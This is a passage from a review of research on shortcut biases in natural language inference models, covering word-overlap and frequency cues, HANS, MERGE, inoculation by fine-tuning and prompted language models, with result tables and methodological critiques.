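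Cheng and colleagues then split Levy/Holt into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that reverse it. They tested four language models before and after training them on a set of valid but counterfactual inferences. The table shows AUC scores, which measure how well a model separates entailments from non-entailments. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Usual pattern, before | Reversed, before | Usual pattern, after | Reversed, after |
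|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Before training, the models scored 8 to 14 points lower on the reversed pairs than on pairs that follow the usual pattern. Training widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, because almost all of the improvement was on the usual pairs. For Llama 3 8B, training added 11.2 points on the usual pairs and 0.8 on the reversed ones.

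Word frequency, like word overlap, is partly a legitimate guide to the answer. Whispering to someone entails talking to them, and general verbs like "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones like "whisper". In WordNet, the general verb in such pairs is about three times as frequent as the specific one. An entailment from a common verb to a rarer one is therefore unusual and may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Cheng and colleagues compared different pairs rather than editing the same ones, so this extra difficulty may explain some of the gap.

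MERGE largely avoids this second problem because replacing the same verb in both sentences raises or lowers verb frequency in both. The difference in verb frequency between the sentences can still shift if one has more verbs than the other, since Cheng and colleagues average over all the verbs in a sentence. But fewer than a quarter of the SNLI seeds have verb replacements, and replacing a noun or adjective doesn't affect verb frequency.

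### Cues that still give the right answer

Zgreabăn and colleagues left the usual shortcuts in place so that the test would be as easy as possible for the models. A model given only the hypothesis still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MNLI variants, compared with 33% for guessing. The variants also mostly keep the original negation words, opposites and word overlap.

This limits what a high score on MERGE can show. A program that answered only by calculating word overlap would give every variant the same answer as its seed, because the overlap doesn't change. Its pattern accuracy would equal its seed accuracy at every threshold, which is the best possible result by the paper's standard, even though the program ignored what the sentences meant.

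Because overlap is the same in every variant, a model's inconsistency across them is evidence that it uses something besides overlap and responds to the particular words, sometimes wrongly. Only seed examples where overlap suggests the wrong label, as in HANS, could show whether the model can label correctly without relying on overlap.

The seeds are also a selected group, because the premise and hypothesis must share at least one replaceable word. This excludes pairs with no overlap, such as the couple on the grass and the people outside. The test therefore gives little information about low-overlap entailments, the pairs on which reverse overlap bias harms performance most. About 49% of the SNLI seeds are entailments, compared with a third of SNLI as a whole.

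### Problems that every model got wrong

Wrong labels in the original data also affect pattern accuracy. If a seed has the wrong label, all of its variants inherit it, and a model that answers every variant correctly is marked wrong on all of them. Some of the clustering in the models' errors must come from these inherited labels.

The 2025 version reports 31 problems for which no model got any variant right. Zgreabăn and colleagues judged that only 29% of these had correct labels. The revision lists 16 such problems from SNLI, and they judged that only four of those had correct labels.

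In 11 of the other 12, the official label is entailment but they think it should be neutral. One premise describes an older gentleman looking at the camera while building a deck. The hypothesis adds that he is wearing overalls, that the deck is stained red and that it is in front of a house. None of these details follows from the premise, but three of the five original annotators chose entailment and the other two chose neutral.

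Some of the other cases are harder to judge. When a premise says that a man in a hard hat looks intimidated, four of five annotators thought it followed that he works in a potentially dangerous field that requires a hard hat. Zgreabăn and colleagues think it doesn't follow, and the models didn't label it as entailment either. The researchers relabelled the problems knowing that every model had failed them, which may have made them more willing to accept the models' answers.

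The models may still have answered neutral for the wrong reason. Extra details like overalls and a red deck lower overlap, so a model with reverse overlap bias would also tend to reject these hypotheses. The 16 problems are only 0.7% of the SNLI seeds, and correcting them would hardly change any model's score. But anyone who treated them as the clearest cases of failed inference would mostly be studying labelling errors.

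## Training on a few test-like examples to see whether the drop disappears

In several of the studies above, a model's score recovered after further training on altered examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed training on a small number of altered examples and using any recovery to diagnose the cause of a drop. If a hundred examples are enough for a recovery, the model probably didn't lack the ability altogether. But the model may have learned something that works only on that test, so a recovery needs as much checking as a drop.

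### Three possible outcomes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on an ordinary corpus, then measure its accuracy on that corpus's test set and on the stress test. The difference is the gap.
2. Continue training on a small sample from the stress test, keeping the rest for testing. Liu and colleagues tried samples of up to 1,000 examples, with each smaller sample contained in the larger ones.
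3. Stop when accuracy on the original corpus's development set has not improved for five passes through the sample.
4. Measure both accuracies again.

If the gap closes and the original accuracy holds, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither accuracy changes, they conclude that the model has a basic weakness. If the original accuracy falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different proportions of each label or contain different cues.

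Liu and colleagues took two models trained on MNLI, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, and trained them further on small sets of examples from five of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues built. They then measured how much of the gap between MNLI and stress-test accuracy remained. On the word overlap and negation tests, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap with little effect on its MNLI accuracy. On the spelling and length tests, neither model improved much. On the number test, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and decomposable attention did so with 750, but both became much less accurate on MNLI.

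The failures to recover are weaker evidence than they look. ESIM's gap on the length test was only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover. On the spelling test, a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better, which suggests that unrecognised words are not the whole problem. But a thousand typing errors are a small fraction of the possible ones, and more examples might have helped.

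The recovery on the number test is even less convincing, because nobody learns arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the test correctly without comparing any numbers:

| Rule | Pairs it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence has "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis has one of these phrases, answer neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
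| Otherwise, answer entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three | 7,596 | 6,233 |

(The rules seem to have premise and hypothesis the wrong way round, since the pair about Tim's cement is an entailment with "less than" in the hypothesis. This doesn't affect the totals.)

ESIM scores about 77% on MNLI, so these rules alone would more than close its gap. They would also explain the loss of accuracy on MNLI, where "more than" in a hypothesis is a much weaker clue to the label.

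### Why a closed gap is ambiguous

A model that recovers on the word overlap test may have stopped treating new words in the hypothesis as a sign of non-entailment, or become used to irrelevant endings. It may instead have memorised the phrase "and true is true", which would not help it with anything else. Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM apparently memorised a similar phrase.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to test the model on examples that differ from the extra training examples in a known way. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS, added them to MNLI, and retrained their four models. BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% in every group of HANS. Decomposable attention still got only 26% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right. Here inoculation detected a real inability, because that model ignores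 word order and can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor" however many examples it gets.

BERT could have achieved its near-perfect score by memorising thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent for constructions whose entailments and non-entailments they withheld together. In each cell, the first number is for non-entailments and the second for entailments.

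| Withheld construction | MNLI only | With other HANS templates added | Average of the two labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 25 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 62.5, 98.5 |
| Relative clauses | 18 / 99 | 84 / 100 | 58.5, 92 |
| "Probably" or "certainly" at the start | 8 / 100 | 84 / 96 | 54, 90 |
| Clause after "said that" or "remembered that" | 22 / 99 | 98 / 43 | 60.5, 70.5 |
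| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50 / 100 | 100 / 3 | 75, 51.5 |
| Main clause beside "unless" or "although" | 0 / 100 | 17 / 97 | 50, 57 |

The first three rows show real transfer, because BERT got much better at non-entailments and stayed accurate on entailments. In the row for "unless" and "because", BERT improved on non-entailments only because it had started answering non-entailment to nearly everything of that form. It gave that answer even when "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" was followed by "The banker ran", which is an entailment. For sentences of this form, BERT distinguished entailments from non-entailments better before the extra training.

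BERT did even worse on passives. McCoy and colleagues withheld entailed passives from the added training data in one experiment and non-entailed passives in another, and BERT scored 0% on the withheld kind both times. Before the extra training, it had got every entailed passive right. When they withheld the entailed passives, every passive premise left in the added data was paired with a non-entailed hypothesis, and BERT seems to have learned that passives mean non-entailment. Leaving out the non-entailed passives would teach the opposite rule. These are single runs of a model whose HANS scores vary a lot by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 0%.

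McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to comparative sentences written by Dasgupta and colleagues. In one example, the premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. After training on HANS-like examples, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It got all the entailments right both before and after the training.

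BERT's gain on short sentences can't have come from memorised templates. It had learned something more general about shared words in a different order, but this was apparently tied to the length of the HANS sentences, most of which are short.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

These experiments added thousands of examples, enough that they could have taught BERT new grammar rather than just brought out what it already knew. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which had happened. BERT's pretraining may never have given it the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, or BERT may have that knowledge but have seen too few examples in MNLI showing that inference depends on it. If the second explanation is right, a small number of examples of one construction should improve BERT's performance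 on others too.

Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times for each amount. They compared these models with the 100 BERT models trained on MNLI alone.

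Average accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding 405 pairs to a training set of hundreds of thousands greatly increases the evidence against the overlap rule, because McCoy and colleagues had counted only 128 full-overlap non-entailments in MNLI that a rule about negation couldn't explain.

Examples that kept the original MNLI premise and changed only the hypothesis worked less well, reaching 44%. Those pairs usually have lower word overlap, so they are weaker evidence against the rule. Training on pairs with scrambled words and random labels had no reliable effect, so it is unlikely that BERT improved just from seeing odd sentences.

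Some of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments rose by 45 points, but accuracy on the entailments fell from 96% to 77%, so the average for the two labels rose by only 13 points, from 62% to 75%. The next table gives the same comparison, in percent, for the four constructions that occur with both labels. The later figures are from training with 1,215 added pairs.

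| Construction in HANS | Non-entailments, before and after | Entailments, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 41, 89 | 100, 86 | 70.5, 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33, 83 | 99, 89 | 66, 86 |
| "And" | 45, 81 | 83, 66 | 64, 73.5 |
| Passives | 1, 13 | 100, 67 | 50.5, 40 |

BERT had no extra training on any of these constructions, so its gains on the first two are good evidence that it already encoded some relevant information but wasn't using it. It got worse on passives, and Min and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may not have provided enough information about them. They also point out that after training on 1,215 examples made by putting sentences into the passive, BERT scored only 1% on the non-entailed passive examples.

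Alternatively, BERT may have learned to answer non-entailment whenever a noun moves from one side of the verb to the other, because the nouns do so in every added pair and the label is always neutral. That rule would raise accuracy on all the non-entailments in the table except the passives, where "The senators were helped by the managers" becomes "The senators helped the managers" and no noun crosses the verb. It would also lower accuracy on entailed passives, where the nouns do cross. The rule fits the results for the other entailments in the lexical overlap group too, since accuracy fell by 22 and 33 points on the two kinds in which a noun crosses the verb, and by 10 to 17 points on the three in which none does.

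A rule like this can't fully explain the results, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the word order doesn't change. But such a rule does mean that the poor results on passives don't show that BERT lacks knowledge of them. After training on McCoy and colleagues' larger set of examples, which included passives with both labels, BERT scored nearly 100% on the group that contains passives.

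### When the training data can't settle the answer

When McCoy and colleagues withheld all the entailed passives, the remaining examples pointed to the wrong answer, so it seems unfair to blame a model for following them. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, give a precise condition for fairness. They treat a sentence as a tree of functions, each taking values from the parts below it and passing a result upwards. Training data are fair if every function receives each of its possible inputs in at least one training example. A learner that only memorises each function's inputs and outputs could then get every test item right.

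Their illustration uses eight formulas of propositional logic. T means true and F means false. The symbol ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and ⇒ ("if ... then") gives F only when the left side is T and the right side is F. Four of the eight formulas are enough for training:

| Training formula | Value of the right side | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
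| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T |

These training formulas show ¬ and ε with both T and F, and ⇒ with all four combinations. The test has the other four formulas, such as T ⇒ ¬T. The third training formula shows that ¬T is F, and the first shows that T ⇒ F is F, so the learner can work out that T ⇒ ¬T is F.

Suppose we replace F ⇒ ¬T in the training data with F ⇒ εF. The data still includes every combination of truth values for ⇒, but it no longer includes ¬ applied to T. The learner then has no way to work out whether T ⇒ ¬T is true or false, so we could conclude nothing about the learner from a wrong answer.

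The middle column matters too, because F ⇒ ¬T is true whatever the value of ¬T, so the learner can't tell from the value of the whole formula what ¬ does to T. The data are fair only if the learner also gets the values of the parts.

Geiger and colleagues then built a fair test for NLI with sentences like "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The sentences could contain "every", "some", "no", "not every" and "does not" in many combinations. They replaced the other words with invented ones, so that the difficulty lay in the logic, not in word meanings. They trained six kinds of model on 500,000 pairs, with labels for the matching phrases as well as for whole sentences, and tested them on 10,000 new pairs. Guessing scores about 33%. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

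| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Separate tree for each sentence | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, reading each sentence in order | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention between the sentences | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Joint tree for both sentences | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| Joint tree with a more powerful combining function | 99.9 | 90.3 |

The LSTM learned its training pairs almost perfectly and still failed the test. The training data contained everything needed, so the failure is due to the model. The last two models did much better because they are designed to match each phrase in the premise with its counterpart in the hypothesis. Without the phrase labels, all six models failed, but that version of the test doesn't meet the fairness condition, so the result isn't evidence that they fail to generalise.

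These models were small and were not pretrained. Pretraining would have been useless for invented words. We can therefore infer little from these results about BERT or later models. The condition also can't be checked exactly for MNLI, because no one can list all the functions in ordinary English. It is still useful to ask whether a learner that had understood all the training examples could work out the answer for a withheld template.

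In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this idea to ordinary sentences with "not". "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers, but the reverse pair is neutral. The test includes each pair in both orders, so the two labels have the same sentence structures and nearly always the same word overlap. BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4% right on similar pairs without "not" and 2.2% on pairs with it. Only 38 of SNLI's training pairs have negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, made almost no difference, though few of them may involve this kind of inference.

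They then trained the models on negated pairs about things such as fruit and boats, and tested them on negated pairs about things such as dogs and buildings. The test was fair because the models had already shown, on pairs without "not", that they knew a dog is an animal. BERT's score rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, and its SNLI accuracy barely changed (90.8% to 90.5%). Since the test words were new, BERT must have learned something general about "not" from the extra examples. ESIM reached 96.2%, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

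### Choosing the examples and the controls

Testing a single sample size can be misleading. With 101 added pairs, Min and colleagues' models got 53% of the subject-object swaps in HANS right, which suggests at most a partial recovery. With 405 they got 100%, and tripling that number brought only small and inconsistent changes elsewhere. Very large samples can mislead in the opposite way, because the model may learn an ability from them that it didn't have. It makes sense to try several sizes, starting with a few dozen pairs, and to train several models at each size. A quick recovery that carries over to other constructions suggests that the model already had the ability but wasn't using it.

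How closely the extra training resembles the test matters at least as much. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) put a single misleading word, such as "nobody" or "cats", in front of SNLI hypotheses. This lowered a small model's accuracy on entailments from 90.2% to 25.8%. After further training on 6,000 pairs, half of them with such words, the model scored 90.1%.

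The extra training and the test used the same misleading words, and each word was chosen to attack a particular label. If "nobody" appeared only with entailments in the extra training, the model could have learned to treat it as a sign of entailment. The retrained model did slightly better with the added words than without them on all three labels, as one would expect if the words had become cues to the correct label. New words, spread evenly over the labels, would have made a better test. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) plans to use inoculation on such words too, so the same precaution applies there.

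Testing a model on new vocabulary isn't always enough to show that it has learned an inference. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, inoculated BERT with up to 3,000 examples of each of several kinds of logical inference, such as "Dave has only visited Israel" entailing "Dave didn't visit Russia". BERT's average score on six of these tests rose from 47.3% to 98.0%. The test examples used new names of people and places but the same sentence templates as the training examples, so BERT could still have memorised the templates. Rozen and colleagues used different templates for training and testing, and their model still seemed to learn the numerical inferences. But in a separate test that reused the templates, the model failed on new number ranges, which showed that it hadn't learned the inferences in general.

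The method for choosing a model's training settings can also affect the result. For each sample size, Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the stress test, regardless of its effect on the original accuracy. That makes gaps look easier to close and may exaggerate the loss of original accuracy. Richardson and colleagues chose the settings with the best average of the two accuracies. BERT then lost only 1.3 points on MNLI, while ESIM lost 5.9 and decomposable attention 6.7, so the loss depends partly on the model, not just on the stress test. Newer models can also lose original accuracy. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tested inference from tables, extra training on altered examples improved a large RoBERTa model's accuracy on them but lowered it on the original test sets.

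A few simple controls would have caught most of the misleading recoveries described here. Reporting scores separately for entailments and non-entailments exposes a model that has only changed which answer it gives most often. Training a model on the hypotheses alone shows how much of the test it can solve without the premise. Geiger, Richardson and Potts also gave the negated pairs to a BERT model with no pretraining. It scored 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%, so cues in the pairs could explain only a small part of the pretrained model's 90.0%.

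None of these studies inoculates separately against unfamiliar structure and changed word overlap, though this would be easy to do. For a paraphrased test, one copy of the model could train on hypotheses with the words reordered and the overlap unchanged, a second on hypotheses with synonyms in the original structure, and a third on the same number of ordinary pairs. All three would then be scored on the paraphrased test, which has both new words and new sentence patterns. If only the first copy recovered, unfamiliar structure would be the likelier cause of the drop. If only the second did, the cause could be overlap or poor handling of synonyms, and separating these would take a further test with synonyms the model already handles correctly.

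## Separating the causes in language models that are prompted, not trained, for inference

Most of the models discussed so far learned the task from SNLI or MNLI, so researchers could count the structures and overlap patterns in their training data. A large language model can instead be given the task in a prompt containing instructions, a premise, a hypothesis and perhaps a few solved examples. Its weights don't change, and it may not have trained on pairs in which overlap predicts entailment. But researchers then have no task-specific training set to compare with the test, and the text the model learned from is vast, often undisclosed, and may include the test.

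### What the model may already have seen

A model that researchers only prompt may still have trained on NLI when its developers taught it to follow instructions. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that the instruction data for the open model OLMo-2-7B included E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. They could not confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 had trained on the same data. A prompted model could therefore have learned the overlap cue from the same sentence pairs as BERT.

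The test items may also have leaked into the training text. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, trained two models of the Llama 3 design on 2 trillion tokens, then searched the training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in NLI tests. They found almost no matches from HANS but many from SNLI and MNLI, probably because the premises in those two come from public sources. Leaving out the matching items hardly changed the models' scores.

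This is reassuring but not conclusive. The smaller model never got above chance on HANS, SNLI or MNLI, so we can infer little from it about models that can do the task. Many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words, so an eight-word match would have to span both sentences of a pair. A model can also benefit without having seen any exact test item, as BERT did when it was trained on new pairs from the HANS templates. *Beyond Memorization* argues that even full access to the training text wouldn't settle the question, because related cases can help indirectly.

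### Counting constructions in open text

For some models, researchers can at least search the training text. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* counts four phrases in the text used to train the open model OLMo 3. The search also finds other uses of the words, such as "much less noise", so the researchers checked 100 examples of each phrase from a corpus of American English to estimate the share that were real instances. The last column below multiplies each count by that share, assuming it is the same in both corpora.

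| Phrase | Occurrences per billion tokens | Real instances in 100 examples | Estimated real instances per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| let alone | 4,261 | 100 | 4,261 |
| much less | 8,671 | 44 | 3,815 |
| not to mention | 3,862 | 38 | 1,468 |
| never mind | 807 | 31 | 250 |

The string "much less" appears twice as often as "let alone", but the estimated number of real uses of the construction is slightly lower. Although these constructions make up a small proportion of text, a trillion tokens would contain about 250,000 real instances of even the rarest. By comparison, the part of MNLI that LIT could edit contains an estimated total of roughly 370 it-clefts. A low score on "never mind" is therefore unlikely to mean that the construction was missing from a large model's training data.

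The same work includes a meaning test that holds overlap fixed. One item begins "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and continues with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder". A model could prefer "easier" just because it knows about rocks, so the test repeats the comparison with "or" in place of "let alone". The model gets the item right if

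S(harder, let alone) − S(easier, let alone) > S(harder, or) − S(easier, or)

where S is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a continuation. The continuation shares six of its eleven words with the first sentence in all four cases, so neither overlap nor general knowledge about rocks can produce a correct result.

Several models with fewer than 400 million parameters passed this test, but models trained on about as much text as a person encounters did no better than chance. The test measures only whether "let alone" moves the probabilities in the right direction, so a model that passes might still give the wrong label in an NLI task.

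Newly written items avoid the problem of leaked tests but can introduce others. Mackintosh and colleagues generated their construction examples from templates, using words of middling frequency to make the examples less similar to earlier training text. The words are therefore less familiar, and some of the sentences are odd, such as "Even getting the robot to succeed was tough, let alone the knapsack". A model might do badly on such items for reasons other than the construction.

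### HANS and the stress tests in a prompt

How researchers present the task can affect scores as much as the test sentences do. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. The models did badly on HANS, SNLI and MNLI when the prompt contained no solved examples, did much better with one, and hardly improved after about ten. The test sentences were the same each time, so a low score without examples is poor evidence that the model can't make the inference.

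Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave five models eight solved SNLI examples and tested them on SNLI, HANS and Naik and colleagues' stress tests. In a second format, each example came with an argument for every label, and the model had to argue for all three labels before choosing one. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four sets of examples, with up to 500 test pairs each time.

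| Model | SNLI, labels only | HANS, labels only | Stress tests, labels only | SNLI, with arguments | HANS, with arguments | Stress tests, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 80.2 |
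| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 81.7 | 68.1 |

The HANS scores combine entailments and non-entailments, which hides any overlap bias. But they do set a limit on it. Half of HANS is entailments, and a model can get at most 100% of those right, so

accuracy on non-entailments ≥ 2 × overall accuracy − 100

With labels only, GPT-4o must have got at least about 76% of the non-entailments right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at least 46%. BERT got between 4% and 16% right in the original study. Even on the worst assumption, the two newer models relied on overlap much less than BERT did. Both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

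The stress-test scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored about 13 points lower on them than on SNLI, but part of that gap could come from the change of corpus, because most of the tests edit MNLI pairs and the comparison includes no unedited MNLI pairs. The single score also combines tests that raise word overlap with tests that lower it, so it can't show which kind of change caused the errors.

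Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 12 points higher on HANS when asked for arguments than when asked only for labels, although the test sentences were the same. At least that much of its shortfall with the label-only prompt must have come from the prompt, and unfamiliar syntax or high word overlap can't have made those pairs impossible for it.

A model that leans towards entailment can score higher on HANS just by predicting entailment less often, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned better about the sentences. For example, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* tested GPT-4o without solved examples, with and without a graph of each sentence's meaning that records who did what to whom. Adding the graphs raised its HANS score from 82% to 87% but lowered its MNLI score from 91% to 75%.

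The researchers found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the two sentences, so GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses, including ones that followed from the premise. The arguments may have had a similar effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost 3 points on SNLI. Scores for each label would help show whether they did.

### Does tuning on NLI create the bias?

If models learn overlap bias from NLI training pairs, a prompted model should have less of it than the same model tuned on such pairs. The Llama and Qwen models that Gao and colleagues tuned on 1,000 MNLI examples scored 69.6% and 72.2% overall on HANS. The prompted DeepSeek model in the table above, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 74.7% even though it did poorly on SNLI.

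This fits the idea that tuning makes the bias worse, as it did in Utama and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa. But the DeepSeek model had extra training in reasoning. Gao and colleagues also don't give HANS scores for their models before tuning, so we can't tell how much of the bias the 1,000 examples added.

A written warning about overlap also had little effect when Gao and colleagues simply put it before each training example. In tests without the warning, accuracy on the non-entailments rose 3.1 points for Llama and fell 1.7 for Qwen. The team's other method, which also trained the models against the opposite advice, raised both scores.

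### The same structure with a different meaning

Construction tests can keep both structure and overlap constant while the correct answer changes. Take these two pairs, based on examples in *Beyond Memorization*:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He hammered the metal flat | The hammering caused the metal to become flat | Entailment |
| I bought the apples fresh | My buying caused the apples to become fresh | Contradiction |

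The two premises have the same sequence of parts, and so do the two hypotheses. If each premise word can match only once, overlap is 3/8 in both pairs. If a model answers "entailment" to both, its error must have another cause, such as treating the adjective as describing a result whenever this pattern appears.

The two hand-made tests that Mackintosh and colleagues used come from *Beyond Memorization*. The first has 435 pairs covering eight constructions. The second has 99 pairs, which use lookalikes of five of those constructions. The table shows accuracy in percent with no solved examples and with three from the first test.

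| | First test, no examples | First test, three examples | Second test, no examples | Second test, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 96 | 58 | 57 |
| o1 | 90 | 90 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 91 | 52 | 50 |
| People | 90 | | 83 | |

The examples helped GPT-4o and Llama on the first test, so part of their original shortfall came from unfamiliarity with that kind of question. The examples didn't help on the second test. One of GPT-4o's errors fits the idea that it reads the pattern as describing a result. Given "I bought the apples fresh", it labelled "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" a contradiction. Five of the hypothesis's nine words occur in the premise, so overlap bias would have pushed it towards the right answer.

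The researchers attribute the lower scores to the second group of constructions being less common, or less closely tied to particular verbs. They assume this without counting the constructions. Counting them would be difficult even in open text, because "bought the apples fresh" contains no fixed phrase to search for, and a parser may not distinguish it from "hammered the metal flat".

The comparison with people is also less reliable than it looks. The human scores measure how often one researcher agreed with another's label, and for the first test the researchers revised the hypotheses until agreement reached 90%. The second test is so small that each pair counts for one percentage point. Mackintosh and colleagues report 64% for GPT-4o on this test without examples, six points higher, perhaps because they used a different prompt or version of the model.

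### Changed instructions and changed sentences

Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model associates an instruction's sentence pattern with a particular subject. They trained OLMo-2 models to complete facts, using one sentence pattern for each type of fact. The 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with the usual pattern and 51% with a pattern from another type of fact. The sentence pattern can therefore itself become a misleading cue, at least when the training data tie it so closely to one kind of question.

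Their NLI results are much weaker evidence. They reworded the instructions around E-SNLI pairs and left the premises and hypotheses unchanged. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% where the instruction counted as familiar and 46% where it counted as unfamiliar. GPT-4o scored 44% and 21%.

However, an instruction counted as familiar for a pair if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. The model had already failed on the unfamiliar combinations, so we would expect a lower score on them even if sentence patterns had no effect. GPT-4o also scored 89% on familiar instructions when antonyms made them nonsensical, twice its score with synonyms, which suggests that something else affected the results.

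*Metaphor and Large Language Models* varies both the prompt and the sentences. It compares premise-hypothesis pairs containing metaphors with versions in which another model, Command R+, rewrote the metaphors in literal language. The table shows Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy in percent and the average edit distance between premise and hypothesis. A larger distance roughly means less overlap.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Distance, original | Distance, rewritten |
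|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 | 35.2 |

The two largest drops are in the datasets where the distance grew most, as we would expect if Qwen relied on shared words. But the rewriting also changed structure and made the sentences slightly longer, and some of the new pairs have the wrong label. For example, "She was Chanel's muse for seven years" entails "She was Chanel's muse", but the rewritten premise says only that she worked as a model for Chanel. Qwen correctly answered non-entailment but was marked wrong. The accuracies also combine both labels, so we can't tell from them whether the errors were mainly on entailments, as reverse overlap bias predicts.

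The prompt mattered far more for a small model, Llama 3 8B, which averaged 61.0% on the five original datasets with a short yes-or-no prompt and 81.5% with one that explained the task in more detail. Rewriting the sentences then lowered its score by 1.9 points. Qwen gained 0.7 points from the longer prompt and lost 4.3 from rewriting. Some of Llama's gain may have come from answering in the expected format, because any answer without a recognisable label counted as wrong.

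### Unfamiliar words

Replacing a word throughout a problem can keep structure and overlap fixed while making the words less familiar, as the scrambled variants in MERGE did. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) similarly replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ in questions about cause and effect. Nine models with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters scored an average of 6.7 points lower on questions about the effect of an intervention. These questions include the probabilities needed for the answer, so replacing the names removed no necessary information.

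Replacing names with symbols lowered the scores of five smaller models by an average of 7.6 points on questions with ordinary names, but by about zero on questions whose names were already invented words. This suggests that the models had benefited from what they knew about smoking and cancer, and that the symbols did little to lower their scores. An NLI model could also benefit from knowing which statements are usually true.

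The larger drops on two other tests, 29.6 and 18.0 points, are less informative because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in questions that depend on everyday knowledge. Even a perfect reasoner may need to know what the nouns are to answer such questions.

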